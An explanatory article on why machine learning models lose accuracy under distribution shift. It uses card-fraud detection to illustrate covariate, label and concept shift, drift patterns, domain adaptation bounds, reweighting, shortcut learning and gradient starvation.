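# Why statistical machine learning models become brittle when their environment changes fast

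## What a learned model assumes about the future

A statistical machine learning model is a rule that a computer fits to past examples and then applies to new cases. Banks use such models to flag suspect payments, and hospitals use them to estimate a patient's risk of disease. They range from linear regression and decision trees to neural networks with billions of parameters. All of them are fitted to data collected before they go into use, and they work well only as long as new cases resemble the old ones in the ways that matter to the task. When the resemblance ends, accuracy can fall quickly, even for a model that passed all its builders' tests. This is called distribution shift, which means any difference between the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes in training and the one in use.

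### Fitting a rule to examples

Payment fraud is a clear example of the problem. A card company wants to know which transactions to stop. Each transaction has an input, X, which lists facts available at the moment of payment, such as product name, purchase amount and device type (*Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features*, 2018). It also has an outcome, Y, which is 1 for fraud and 0 for a genuine purchase. The company sees X immediately but learns Y later, if at all. A transaction whose outcome it knows is called a labelled case.

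Labels cost money. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2018) describes a detection system, built with the payments firm Worldline, that raised 100 alerts a day. Investigators found out whether each alert was a real fraud by contacting the cardholder. Staff costs and the organisation of the work determined the number of alerts. A classifier on the same budget would get about 700 labelled cases a week, however active fraudsters were.

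The standard account of how such a classifier learns comes from Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*. Inputs arrive from a fixed but unknown distribution P(X). Outcomes follow from them according to a second fixed and unknown distribution, P(Y|X), the probability of each outcome given the input. The learner has a stock of candidate rules f and a loss function L, which puts a cost on each wrong answer (in the simplest case 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise). What the company cares about is the risk, the average loss over all the transactions that the two distributions could produce:

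R(f) = E[ L(Y, f(X)) ]

Nobody can compute this, because nobody knows the distributions. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) puts the average loss on the n training examples in its place,

R_emp(f) = (1/n) Σ L(Yᵢ, f(Xᵢ)),

and picks the rule that makes this average smallest. Vapnik points out that least squares and maximum likelihood, two of the oldest methods in statistics, are both cases of ERM. Ordinary neural network training is largely another.

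Vapnik's bounds show that when examples are few relative to the flexibility of the candidate rules, even zero training error does not guarantee a small error on new cases. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) recounts a 2017 demonstration in which Zhang and colleagues gave every picture in a standard image collection a random label and trained a neural network on them. The network still reached zero training error by memorising the labels, which contained no pattern, and it did no better than guessing on new pictures.

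### What a held-out score guarantees

Builders therefore keep some labelled cases out of training and count the model's mistakes on those. The mathematics behind this habit is short. Suppose the m held-out cases are independent draws from the same distribution as the cases to come, and played no part in choosing the model. Then, by Hoeffding's inequality, the true error rate lies within

√( ln(2/δ) / (2m) )

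of the held-out error rate, with probability at least 1 − δ. For 10,000 held-out cases and 95% confidence that is about 1.4 percentage points. For 700 cases, one week of the fraud team's work, it is about 5. The bound holds for any model, however complicated, and for any distribution.

The guarantee that performance on held-out cases will carry over to fresh ones weakens as people reuse the same test set to choose between models. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) illustrates this with a worst case, which few teams would produce in practice. Builders generate k classifiers that guess at random, keep those that beat 50% on the n held-out cases, and combine them by majority vote. The vote can beat chance by a margin of order √(k/n) on the held-out cases, but it does no better than chance on fresh ones.

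A changing world breaks the other condition, that past and future cases come from one distribution. In *Statistical Learning Theory*, von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008) explain that the standard theory allows the distribution to have any shape, labels to contain errors, and identical inputs to have different outcomes. But it requires the examples to be independent and the distribution to stay fixed, so it does not account for change over time. Lecture notes by Bousquet, in *Statistical Learning Theory*, explain that independence means each new observation yields as much information as possible, while identical distribution makes the observations informative about the underlying phenomenon. If 700 cases are not independent, they may carry only as much information as 200 that are, and if they do not share a distribution with future cases, they may describe a situation that no longer exists.

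The fraud classifier violates the theory's assumptions even before any fraudster changes his methods. In the data that Carcillo and colleagues used, about 0.2% of transactions were fraudulent, so 700 transactions picked at random would contain one or two frauds. No company would pay investigators to check that many transactions for so few frauds, so they check the ones the model rates riskiest instead. The labelled cases are therefore a sample selected by the model. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) identifies this as a source of bias in evaluation. Once the model's decision, or the outcome itself, affects which labels arrive, the error rate on the labelled cases no longer estimates the error rate on all cases.

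The low fraud rate also makes accuracy a poor score. A rule that labels every payment genuine is 99.8% accurate but catches no fraud. Carcillo and colleagues instead measure the share of each day's alerts that are real frauds, which is closer to what the company pays for.

Even a sensible score on a properly random sample measures performance only for the period the sample came from. *Drift Happens* (2026) warns that held-out results can look strong while the model fails on later data. If a team shuffles last year's transactions and holds out a tenth of them, the training and test sets both contain transactions from every week, so the score measures how well the model predicts transactions from weeks it was trained on. Training on the earlier months and testing on the later ones is closer to real use, but it can also detect only changes that have already happened.

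### Covariate, label and concept shift

To say what has changed, it helps to split the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X)

For the card company, P(X) is how common each type of payment is, and P(Y|X) is how often a payment of that type is fraudulent. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) defines the main kinds of shift by changing one factor and keeping the other fixed.

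In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not. Suppose that customers move from laptops to phones, and phone purchases rise from a tenth of all payments to half, while a phone purchase of a given product at a given price stays as risky as before. The model had few phone purchases to learn from, and its mistakes on them can now affect half of all payments instead of a tenth. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) cites researchers who differ over how much this matters. One group regards changes in P(Y|X) as the most important kind, because they force an update of the model. Another author argues that changes in P(X) matter too, because they can make accuracy on once-rare cases more important. The phone example supports the second view for any model that is less accurate on some kinds of input, as all models are in practice.

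Label shift is a change in P(Y), the overall frequency of each outcome, while P(X|Y) stays the same. Suppose fraud doubles from 0.2% of transactions to 0.4% because more criminals have taken up the same methods, while fraudulent and honest payments each look the same as before. By Bayes' rule, a payment that used to have a 10% chance of being fraud now has a chance of about 18%. Every payment's odds of fraud rise by the same factor, so the ranking from most to least suspicious stays the same. With the old estimates, a company that investigates the 100 most suspicious payments each day would still pick the right ones, but a company that blocks every payment above a fixed probability would block too few.

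P(Y|X) also changed in that example, so the categories overlap. Webb and colleagues note that P(Y) cannot change unless P(X) or P(Y|X) changes too. Label shift is best understood as a special case in which a change in a single number, here the fraud rate, accounts for the whole shift.

Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), so that the same input now has a different correct answer. For example, small gift-card purchases from a customer's usual device may be nearly always genuine until fraudsters discover that the model approves them. Webb and colleagues observe that a new form of fraud changes the probabilities only for the payments it resembles, while other forms of fraud can continue unchanged. A model may therefore stay accurate on almost all payments but be badly wrong about those that resemble the new fraud, and losses accumulate there.

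Which kind of change to expect depends partly on what causes what. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) matches the split P(X)P(Y|X) to problems of predicting effects from causes, and the reverse split, P(Y)P(X|Y), to problems of inferring causes from effects. Medical diagnosis is the usual example of the second type. Diseases cause symptoms, so an epidemic changes how many people are ill without changing the symptoms of each illness. Webb and colleagues doubt that real tasks divide so neatly, and fraud detection supports their doubt because causation can run in both directions. Fraud causes strange purchases when a thief uses a stolen card, but a shop's compromised card reader can itself cause fraud.

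A learned model has to assume that something will stay fixed. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* illustrates this with a classifier of cats and dogs. If every label flips, so that all cats now count as dogs, the pictures look the same as they would if nothing had changed. No method that uses only the pictures can handle both cases. Each remedy for distribution shift therefore has to rule out some changes in advance, and its guarantee covers only the changes that remain.

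The terminology in the literature is inconsistent. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) lists seven names for a change in P(Y|X) alone. Webb and colleagues give "prior probability shift" as one of them, while *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* reserves that term for a change in P(Y). Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, extend "concept shift" to include the arrival of new classes, such as when a classifier trained only on cats and dogs is given a picture of a fox. It is safer to check which probability an author means than to rely on the term.

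### Sudden, gradual and recurring drift

Distribution shift does not have to happen over time. When a model built in one country is used in another, the shift is present from the first day. Drift is distribution shift that unfolds over time, and its pattern matters as well as its kind.

Sudden drift replaces one distribution with another between one observation and the next, or almost that fast. For example, if a data breach puts a hundred thousand card numbers on sale overnight, the frauds can look different by morning. Gradual drift takes longer, and *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) distinguishes two forms of it. The distribution may pass through a series of intermediate stages (many authors call this incremental drift and keep "gradual" for the other form), or old and new cases may arrive mixed together, with the share of new ones rising.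 Webb and colleagues give the introduction of chips in credit cards as an example of incremental drift. As more customers received the new cards, the types of fraud suited to those cards spread, until everyone had a chip and the change stopped. This was arguably a mixture too, since old and new cards circulated side by side for a while.

In recurring drift, an earlier distribution returns. Shopping before Christmas differs from shopping in February but resembles shopping before the previous Christmas, so year-old data can be more useful than last month's. Very short episodes are difficult to handle. Webb and colleagues mention the online sales on the Monday after Thanksgiving. A system that adapts to that day's shopping may be less accurate for the rest of the week unless it can restore its earlier model.

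These terms don't describe the size of a change. To measure it, Webb and colleagues choose a distance between distributions. They define the magnitude of a drift as the distance between its start and its end, and its path length as the total distance covered along the way. The average drift rate is path length divided by time. A purely seasonal business has zero drift magnitude from one January to the next but a positive path length, because its distribution changes during the year.

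### What counts as brittle, and what counts as fast

A model's accuracy can fall after deployment because the model is out of date or because the task has become harder. Suppose that last spring 50 of the fraud team's 100 daily alerts were real frauds, and now only 30 are. The old model may rely on patterns that no longer hold, or fraudsters may have become so good at imitating ordinary customers that no model could do much better. The team can find out which by training a new model on current data and comparing the two. If the new model finds 31 frauds per 100 alerts, the task became harder, whereas 48 would mean the old model was out of date.

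A model is brittle, then, when a change in its environment leaves it much less accurate than a model freshly trained on the new data. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) divides the old model's accuracy by the new model's, while the earlier *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (2021) used the difference between the two. In the fraud example, the ratio is 30/31, or 0.97, in the first case and 30/48, or 0.63, in the second. The acceptable ratio depends on the application. Iovine and colleagues suggest 0.9 as one possible tolerance, but use 0.6 in their own test on satellite images.

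The comparison between the old model and a new one is less reliable when labels are scarce. A new model fitted to a single week of 700 cases may well perform worse than the old one, which would make the old one look sound. Iovine and colleagues cap their ratio at 1 when the old model performs better. A fair comparison needs many labels from the new period, and these often become available only later.

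Whether an environment changes fast for a learner also depends on how quickly labels arrive. A change is fast if the environment shifts a lot in the time it takes to collect enough labelled data to learn its new state, so the natural unit for the drift rate is change per labelled observation. Suppose a new fraud method is used for six weeks and then abandoned. A company that gets 700 labels a week collects at most 4,200 labelled cases in that time, few of which will involve the new method. For a competitor that faces the same criminals but gets 70,000 labels a week, the drift rate is a hundred times lower. The smaller company can get more data by using older cases, but some of those will be from before the change.

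Delays in getting labels make the problem worse. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports that a card issuer had blocked only 1% of compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day. Most of the rest took up to a week or ten days. In a six-week fraud campaign, more than a week may therefore pass before most of the first victims' cases have labels. Labels for card fraud still arrive relatively quickly. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) puts the wait at months to years for insurance claims and at years for some clinical predictions. If an insurer's claims take two years to settle, even a change that spreads over eighteen months is fast, because it finishes before the first affected claims have labels.

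## How a changed distribution adds error

A model can lose accuracy because the mix of inputs changes, because the correct answers change, or because both happen at once. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on the error that such a change can add. They call the distribution behind the training data the source, and the one the model meets in use the target. For any classifier h from a set H of candidate rules,

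ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the classifier's error rates on the source and the target, d(S, T) is a divergence between the two input distributions, and λ is the combined error of the best single rule for both.

### The terms of the bound

A held-out test estimates the source error. Half the divergence is the largest difference between source and target in how often two rules in H disagree about a payment, taken over all pairs of rules. If two rules disagree on 1% of last spring's payments and 6% of this autumn's, half the divergence is at least 5 percentage points. A change in a feature that none of the rules use adds nothing. Ben-David and colleagues chose this measure over the more common L1 distance partly because the L1 distance counts every difference between the distributions, whether or not it could cause a mistake. The L1 distance also cannot be estimated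 accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions.

λ is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any rule in H achieves, and h* is the rule that achieves it. The bound follows in three steps. On the source, h and h* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Their disagreement rate on the target is at most ½ d higher than on the source. The target error of h exceeds that of h* by at most their disagreement rate on the target. Combining these steps and replacing the sum of h*'s two errors with λ gives the formula.

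The divergence needs no labels. The company can mix spring and autumn payments and train a second classifier to tell which period each came from. If the best such classifier is no better than guessing, the divergence is zero. If it separates the periods perfectly, half the divergence is 1, and the bound allows an error rate of 100%. (Strictly, the second classifier has to come from the set of disagreements between pairs of rules in H, and finding the best one is computationally intractable for most useful sets, so people settle for approximations.)

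A finite sample also requires a safety margin, which for m unlabelled inputs from each period is

4 √( (2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m ),

where v is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the candidate rules are, and 1 − δ is the confidence level. For linear rules over 20 features, v is 21. With a million payments from each period and 95% confidence, the margin is still about 10 percentage points, which is useless to a company whose fraud rate is 0.2%. The bound is better at separating the ways in which error can enter than at forecasting how much will.

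### Why unlabelled data cannot reveal λ

Suppose that small gift-card purchases from a customer's usual device make up 3% of payments in both spring and autumn. In spring all of them are genuine, in autumn all of them are fraudulent, and nothing else changes. The inputs have the same distribution in both periods, so the divergence is zero. A model that made no mistakes in spring has an error rate of 3% in autumn. Any single rule must get each of these purchases wrong in one period or the other, so λ is at least 3%.

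If the gift-card purchases had stayed genuine, λ could be zero, but the autumn inputs would look the same, as the pictures did when the cat and dog labels flipped. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) proved impossibility results for learners that have labels from the source but only inputs from the target. The assumptions they examined included a small distance between the input distributions, which corresponds to the divergence, and the existence of one rule with low error on both, which corresponds to λ.

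A few target labels change the situation. Ben-David and colleagues analysed a learner that minimises a mixture of the two training errors, with weight α on the target cases and 1 − α on the source cases. For any rule, this mixture differs from the target error by at most (1 − α)(½ d + λ), before sampling error. A larger α therefore reduces the bias from old data, but makes the model depend more on a small number of new labels. In their experiments on sentiment classification, intermediate values of α did better than using only old cases, only new cases, or all cases with equal weight. (Error bounds for steady drift face the same trade-off at every moment.)

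### Bounds that measure concept shift directly

λ combines concept shift with the limitations of the candidate rules, since it is also large when no rule in H fits either distribution well. Some later bounds replace it with a direct measure of concept shift, the average difference between the old and new answers for the same input. Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, pointed out that this average has no definite value when some inputs occur in only one of the two distributions. If nobody paid by smartwatch in spring, there is no spring fraud rate for smartwatch payments to compare with the autumn one.

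Their solution is to compare neighbouring inputs instead of identical ones. Optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another, pairs old inputs with new ones that are mostly close by. The cost of the move measures covariate shift, and the average difference between the outcome distributions of paired inputs measures concept shift. The revised version of the work, Chen and Xia (2026), *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, states the bound as

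target error ≤ source error + L_h L′ × (covariate shift) + L × (concept shift).

L_h is the most that the model's output can change per unit of change in the input. L limits how fast the loss changes with the true outcome, and L′ limits how fast it changes with the model's output. The same covariate shift can therefore add more error when a model's output changes steeply with its inputs. The bound also covers regression and problems with many classes, whereas the 2010 result covered problems with two classes.

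Chen and Xia tested the bound on a competition dataset of 9,000 enzyme mutations. Contestants had to predict stability for enzyme families they had no data on. Chen and Xia trained a small neural network on 60 families and applied it to the other 120. The estimated bounds were mostly just above the actual errors, and concept shift between families accounted for much of the loss. On PACS, a collection of images in different artistic styles, the bound was much looser, although it rose and fell with the actual error.

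The estimate of concept shift uses outcomes from the target, so it has the same problem as λ. It can help explain a loss once labels arrive, but it can't be used to predict one. It also counts some randomness as shift. Two identical payments can have different outcomes by chance, and the estimator adds that difference to the total even if nothing has changed.

### Reweighting old cases

If only P(X) has changed, the old labels are still right and only their proportions are wrong. In 2000 the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira proposed correcting the proportions by importance weighting. Each training case x gets the weight

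w(x) = p_T(x) / p_S(x),

which is how common such cases are in the target divided by how common they were in the source. The weighted average loss on source data then has the same expected value as the ordinary average loss on target data, and the learner minimises that instead.

Suppose a company has 1,000 labelled payments, 900 from laptops (group A) and 100 from phones (group B), but in use 10% of payments come from laptops and 90% from phones. Laptop payments get a weight of 0.1/0.9, or 1/9, and phone payments a weight of 0.9/0.1, or 9. The 900 laptop payments then count as 100 and the 100 phone payments as 900, which matches the mix in use.

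But there are still only 100 phone payments. The effective sample size, the number of equally weighted cases that would give an equally precise estimate, is

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (900 × 1/81 + 100 × 81) ≈ 123.

The company has labels for 1,000 payments, but its estimates are only as precise as they would be with about 123 equally weighted payments. If it uses the labels to estimate a fixed model's error rate in the new environment, the 95% margin from Hoeffding's inequality widens from about 4 percentage points to about 12. Precision falls because the weights are uneven. A few heavily weighted payments determine most of the result, and one mislabelled phone payment counts as much as 81 laptop payments.

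Shimodaira also considered a compromise: raising the weights to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, the weights in the example become 1/3 and 3, and the effective sample size rises to 360. But the model is then fitted to an even split between laptops and phones, when the real one is 10/90. It is better not to weight at all when the candidate rules include one that is right for both groups, because unweighted training will find that rule given enough data from either mix, and weights only add noise. Weights are most useful when the rules are too simple to fit both groups at once, so that training has to trade accuracy on one group for accuracy on the other.

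This kind of correction depends on two conditions. Every input that can occur in the target must also be possible in the source, a condition Chen and Xia call support overlap. The correct answer for each input must also be the same in both, a condition that lecture slides by Mohri include in their definition of the problem. If phone fraud itself has changed, the second condition fails, and weighting makes the model rely more on outdated phone labels. The company also has to estimate the weights, usually with a classifier that separates old inputs from new ones, and errors in that classifier carry over into the model.

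### Inputs that training never covered

The other condition fails when the target contains inputs with no counterpart in training. The weight formula then divides by zero. Weighting can only change how much each of the company's existing cases counts, and the company has no cases like these. The model's predictions for such inputs depend mostly on what kind of model it is.

Suppose a fraud model is trained on payments of up to $500, and the company then raises its limit to $2,000. A decision tree sorts payments into groups through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the amount is over $400, and predicts the average outcome of the training payments in the same group. Training can't put a useful threshold above $500, because there are no payments there to separate. If the last threshold is $400, and 2% of the training payments above it were fraudulent, the tree gives any payment above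 $400 a 2% chance of fraud, whether it is for $2,000 or $20,000. Random forests average many trees and boosted trees add them up, so their predictions don't change with the amount above $500 either.

By contrast, a ReLU network, a common type of neural network, is built from units that each compute max(0, a·x + b), which is zero on one side of a boundary and a sloping straight line on the other. Combining these units gives a function made of a finite number of flat or sloping pieces. As the amount rises with everything else fixed, the function eventually passes its last bend and continues in a straight line. Some bends may lie a little beyond the training data, so the prediction may be only roughly linear at first.

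The slope of that line matters a great deal, but the training data may do little to determine it. Fraud networks typically produce a score in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of fraud to the probability of no fraud. Suppose the score at $500 is −4, a probability of 1.8%. If the score rises by 0.4 for every further $100, it reaches 2 at $2,000, a probability of 88%. If it falls by 0.4 instead, it reaches −10, or about 0.005%. If the last bend is just below $500, networks with either slope can fit the training payments almost equally well, even though the first would block nearly every large payment and the second would approve them all.

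Neither type of model is better in general. A straight line is a good guess when the real relation continues in the same direction, and a constant is safer when the relation levels off. You can't tell from the held-out score which is true, because the held-out payments were also under $500.

Training data can miss combinations of ordinary values as well as extreme values. A payment, for example, can be ordinary in each of its features but new in their combination. Twenty yes-or-no features can combine in over a million ways, and a team that gets 700 labelled cases a week sees at most 700 of those combinations in that time. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* shows that even under very strong assumptions about how source and target are related, the total amount of data a learner needs can grow without limit as the number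 of possible inputs grows. It also describes settings in which, if the assumptions linking the two distributions hold, most of that data can be unlabelled inputs from the target, which are usually much cheaper to collect.

### Attributing a drop in accuracy

These problems call for different responses, so a team whose model has got worse needs to know which one it has. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, developed a method for dividing up the loss. It compares the old and new relation between inputs and outcomes only on a shared distribution of inputs, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both periods. If an input's density was p(x) in training and is q(x) in use, its density in the shared distribution is proportional to

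p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

For the laptop and phone payments above, this gives an even split. Suppose the model used to be wrong on 5% of laptop payments and 20% of phone payments, and that fraudsters have since changed their methods on phones, so that it is now wrong on 30% of those. The calculation changes one thing at a time:

| Mix of payments | Error rates used (laptop, phone) | Overall error | Increase |
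|---|---|---|---|
| Training (90/10) | Old (5%, 20%) | 6.5% | |
| Shared (50/50) | Old (5%, 20%) | 12.5% | 6 points |
| Shared (50/50) | New (5%, 30%) | 17.5% | 5 points |
| In use (10/90) | New (5%, 30%) | 27.5% | 10 points |

Error rises by 21 points in total. Of these, 6 come from a greater share of payments that were already hard for the model, 5 from concept shift, and 10 from payments that are common now but were rare in training.

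The division depends partly on the choice of shared distribution. The same change in phone fraud would account for 1 point of the loss if measured on the training mix and 9 points if measured on the mix in use. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the split between the two covariate terms can be somewhat arbitrary, but report that their qualitative conclusions changed little with the choice of shared distribution. The method also needs labelled cases from the new period, though fewer than training a new model would need.

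In practice there are too many kinds of input to list in a table, so Cai and colleagues train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. Inputs that it can't confidently classify count as shared by the old and new data, and they get more weight.

One test of the method used American census data, where the task was to predict whether a person has a job. The training data contained too many people aged 25 or under, whose employment is easier to predict because most are still in school. The method attributed the loss of accuracy on the general population to covariate shift, much of it on types of people already present in training. Reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. In a harsher test, the training data contained nobody over 25. The method attributed most of the loss to inputs that were rare or absent in training, which reweighting cannot fix. Training on additional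 people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%.

Another test concerned concept shift. A model trained to predict employment in West Virginia was 70% accurate there but only 61% accurate in Maryland, and the method attributed much of the loss to a change in P(Y|X). Cai and colleagues had created this change by leaving education out of the inputs. Suppose, for example, that 80% of graduates and 60% of non-graduates of a certain age are employed in both states. If 20% of people that age are graduates in one state and 40% in the other, the employment rates are 64% and 68%. When education is left out, people with identical inputs therefore have different chances of having a job in the two states, even though education has the same effect in both. When the researchers put education back and retrained the model on West Virginia, it reached 70% accuracy in Maryland without any Maryland training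 data.

In all these tests, the researchers knew the cause in advance because they had built the shift themselves. The tests are a fair check on whether the method gives the right answer, but a team with a real failure would have to guess which variable was missing. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that helps narrow the search. It first looks for subgroups with an unacceptably large loss, then tests whether shifts in particular variables can explain that loss.

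Cai and colleagues also used their method to study why a popular remedy, domain-adversarial training (DANN), failed on satellite images. DANN fits a neural network so that its internal features predict the outcome on the source but have similar distributions for source and target inputs. This is meant to reduce both the source error and the divergence in the 2010 bound. The training images were from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 onwards. DANN reduced the loss from covariate shift in the features, but the loss from a changed relation between features and outcomes grew, and the model was no more accurate than one trained by ERM.

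Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, used a counterexample to show that a model can fail on the target even when the features match and the source error is low. Suppose half the payments in each period are fraudulent, and a network maps spring frauds and autumn genuine payments to one feature value and all other payments to another. The features then have the same distribution in spring and autumn, but a classifier built on them can be perfect in spring and wrong about every payment in autumn. Matching the features has moved all the error into λ, which can't be estimated from unlabelled data.

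### Which kind of shift is most common

In *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023, last revised August 2025) examined which of these shifts occur in tabular data (data arranged in rows and columns, such as bank records). They assembled 8 datasets with naturally occurring shifts and formed 172 pairs of training and target distributions. They then compared 45 methods on these pairs, in 90,000 configurations. The methods included ERM and distributionally robust training, which minimises the worst average loss over a range of possible distributions. Concept shift was the most common kind, although machine learning research has concentrated on covariate shift. The robust methods did no better than ordinary ones, and the choice of underlying model and its settings mattered more than the range of distributions used in robust training.

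Zeng, Liu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, using 7,650 pairs across three tabular datasets. They contrast tabular data with image data, where covariate shift dominates. They attribute the difference to tables often leaving out variables that affect the outcome, as in the education example, whereas a picture usually contains everything needed to identify what is in it. This explanation is plausible, but the two studies are not independent, because Liu and Namkoong worked on both. Thousands of pairs from a few datasets also give much less evidence about other datasets than the same number of pairs from many datasets would.

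*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), a separate benchmark of 15 tabular classification tasks, found instead that accuracy loss was strongly related to label shift. Both findings can be right because label shift usually changes P(Y|X) too. A study that divides shifts into changes in P(X) and changes in P(Y|X) will therefore count much label shift as concept shift. If only the fraud rate has changed, a company can correct its model's probabilities using just the new rate, but if fraudsters have changed their methods, it needs new labels for the affected payments.

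## Why training picks patterns that do not last

A change in P(Y|X) harms a model only if the model relies on a relation that has changed. Inputs usually contain several features that predict the outcome, and some of these, called shortcuts, do so through a relation that may not hold elsewhere. Suppose one gang committed most of last spring's card fraud and always bought headphones. The product name would predict fraud very well until the gang started buying something else. ERM minimises training loss, which does not depend on how long a relation will last.

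### Colour and shape

Imagine pictures of two classes of object that differ in shape and colour. Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and always will. Colour agrees with it 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time later. Given the label, the two cues are independent, so the training pictures divide up as follows:

| | Shape right | Shape wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Colour right | 67.5% | 22.5% |
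| Colour wrong | 7.5% | 2.5% |

The cues disagree on 30% of the pictures, and colour is right on three quarters of those. On the rest, both cues give the same answer, so the best rule is to always follow colour, which is right 90% of the time. Shape should affect only the confidence in that answer, which is 96% when the cues agree and 75% when they don't.

When the relation reverses, the colour rule's accuracy falls to 10%, while a rule based on shape alone would still be right 75% of the time. But until then the shape rule would have been 15 points less accurate, so colour was the better feature to use.

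As with the flipped cat and dog labels, unlabelled pictures can't show which cue has changed. If the classes are equally common, the share of pictures on which colour and shape agree drops from 70% to 30% whichever of the two has reversed. The original training data can't show this either, because they would be the same whichever cue was going to fail. A second training set in which colour agreed with the label at a different rate would at least give a hint. Invariant risk minimization, a training method discussed later, relies on such hints.

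*Gradient Starvation* (2020) reports a test close to this example. The task was to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, with a quarter of the labels wrong, so a rule based on shape could match the labels at most 75% of the time. The digits were red or green, and colour agreed with the label 90% of the time in one training set, 80% in another and 10% in the test set. A network trained by ERM reached 91.1% accuracy on its training pictures and 23.7% on the test pictures. It had probably also memorised some wrong labels, since no rule can exceed 90% on new pictures made the same way as either training set. A network trained by the same method on grey digits scored 73.0% on the test set.

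*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this kind of failure structural, because the best rule for the training data has to include the shortcut. It cites a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn the ink marks around lesions they judged cancerous, and their judgement may have used information that was not in the picture. A network that ignored the ink would have scored worse in testing. In use there would be no ink, because the network would be helping to make the diagnosis.

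### Simplicity bias

Training can favour a shortcut for its simplicity as well as its accuracy. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which several features each predicted the label perfectly but differed in complexity. They measured a feature's complexity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. The boundary needs one piece if all negative cases lie below zero and all positive cases above it, and four if positive and negative cases alternate in five bands along a line.

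One dataset had a single one-cut feature and 49 five-band features. To find out which features a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled a feature's values among the examples, which breaks its link to the label. Shuffling the one-cut feature made the network's predictions no better than chance, but shuffling all the others together had no effect. The result was the same with 249 five-band features. The networks could learn the five-band features, since they reached 100% accuracy with the same number of examples once the one-cut feature was removed.

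Shah and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer learns to rely on the simpler of two predictive features in a simplified dataset. The first feature is −1 for one class and 1 for the other. The second is 0 for one class and either −1 or 1 for the other. The remaining features are noise. Much of the result comes from the first steps of training, when gradient descent adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the average loss. Every case pushes the weight on the first feature the same way. The cases with −1 and 1 on the second feature push its weight in opposite directions and nearly cancel, so that weight stays close to its small random starting value. By the time the network classifies almost every case correctly, the weight on the first feature is larger than the weight on the second by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of input features.

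The proof assumes small random starting weights and many more examples than inputs, but the experiments covered several larger networks. In one experiment, each picture showed a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks all used only the digit, although one of them could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy when the vehicle was the only cue. In another experiment, a simple feature was right 95% of the time and many complex ones were right 100% of the time. The networks still used the simple one and scored about 95%, so this preference lowered their accuracy even without any shift in the data.

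These datasets are artificial. Shah and colleagues hypothesise that real shortcuts tend to be simple, which is plausible for colours, backgrounds and ink marks. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) attribute the reliance on partly synthetic data to the lack of a general definition of a feature, and they define one rigorously only for networks with one hidden layer. Without a general definition, nobody can list the features of an ordinary photograph and rank them by simplicity.

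### Gradient starvation

Simplicity affects which feature a network learns first. Gradient starvation is an explanation of why it may then never learn the others. It depends on cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. If a network gives a case the score f, and the label y is −1 or 1, the loss is

log(1 + e^(−m)), where m = y·f.

The margin m is large when the network is confident and right. Each picture pulls on the weights with a strength of 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.5 at a margin of 0 but about 0.018 at a margin of 4. So once colour alone has given a picture a margin of 4, that picture contributes about 1/28 as much to learning shape as it did at the start. Pictures that the network gets wrong by relying on colour still pull strongly, but there may be few of them.

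*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which introduced the term, illustrates this with photographs of cats and dogs. The training photographs were altered so that light intensity indicated which animal was shown, but the test photographs were not altered. Whiskers and body outlines were still visible in training, but each appeared in far fewer photographs than the difference in light, and the network failed to learn them.

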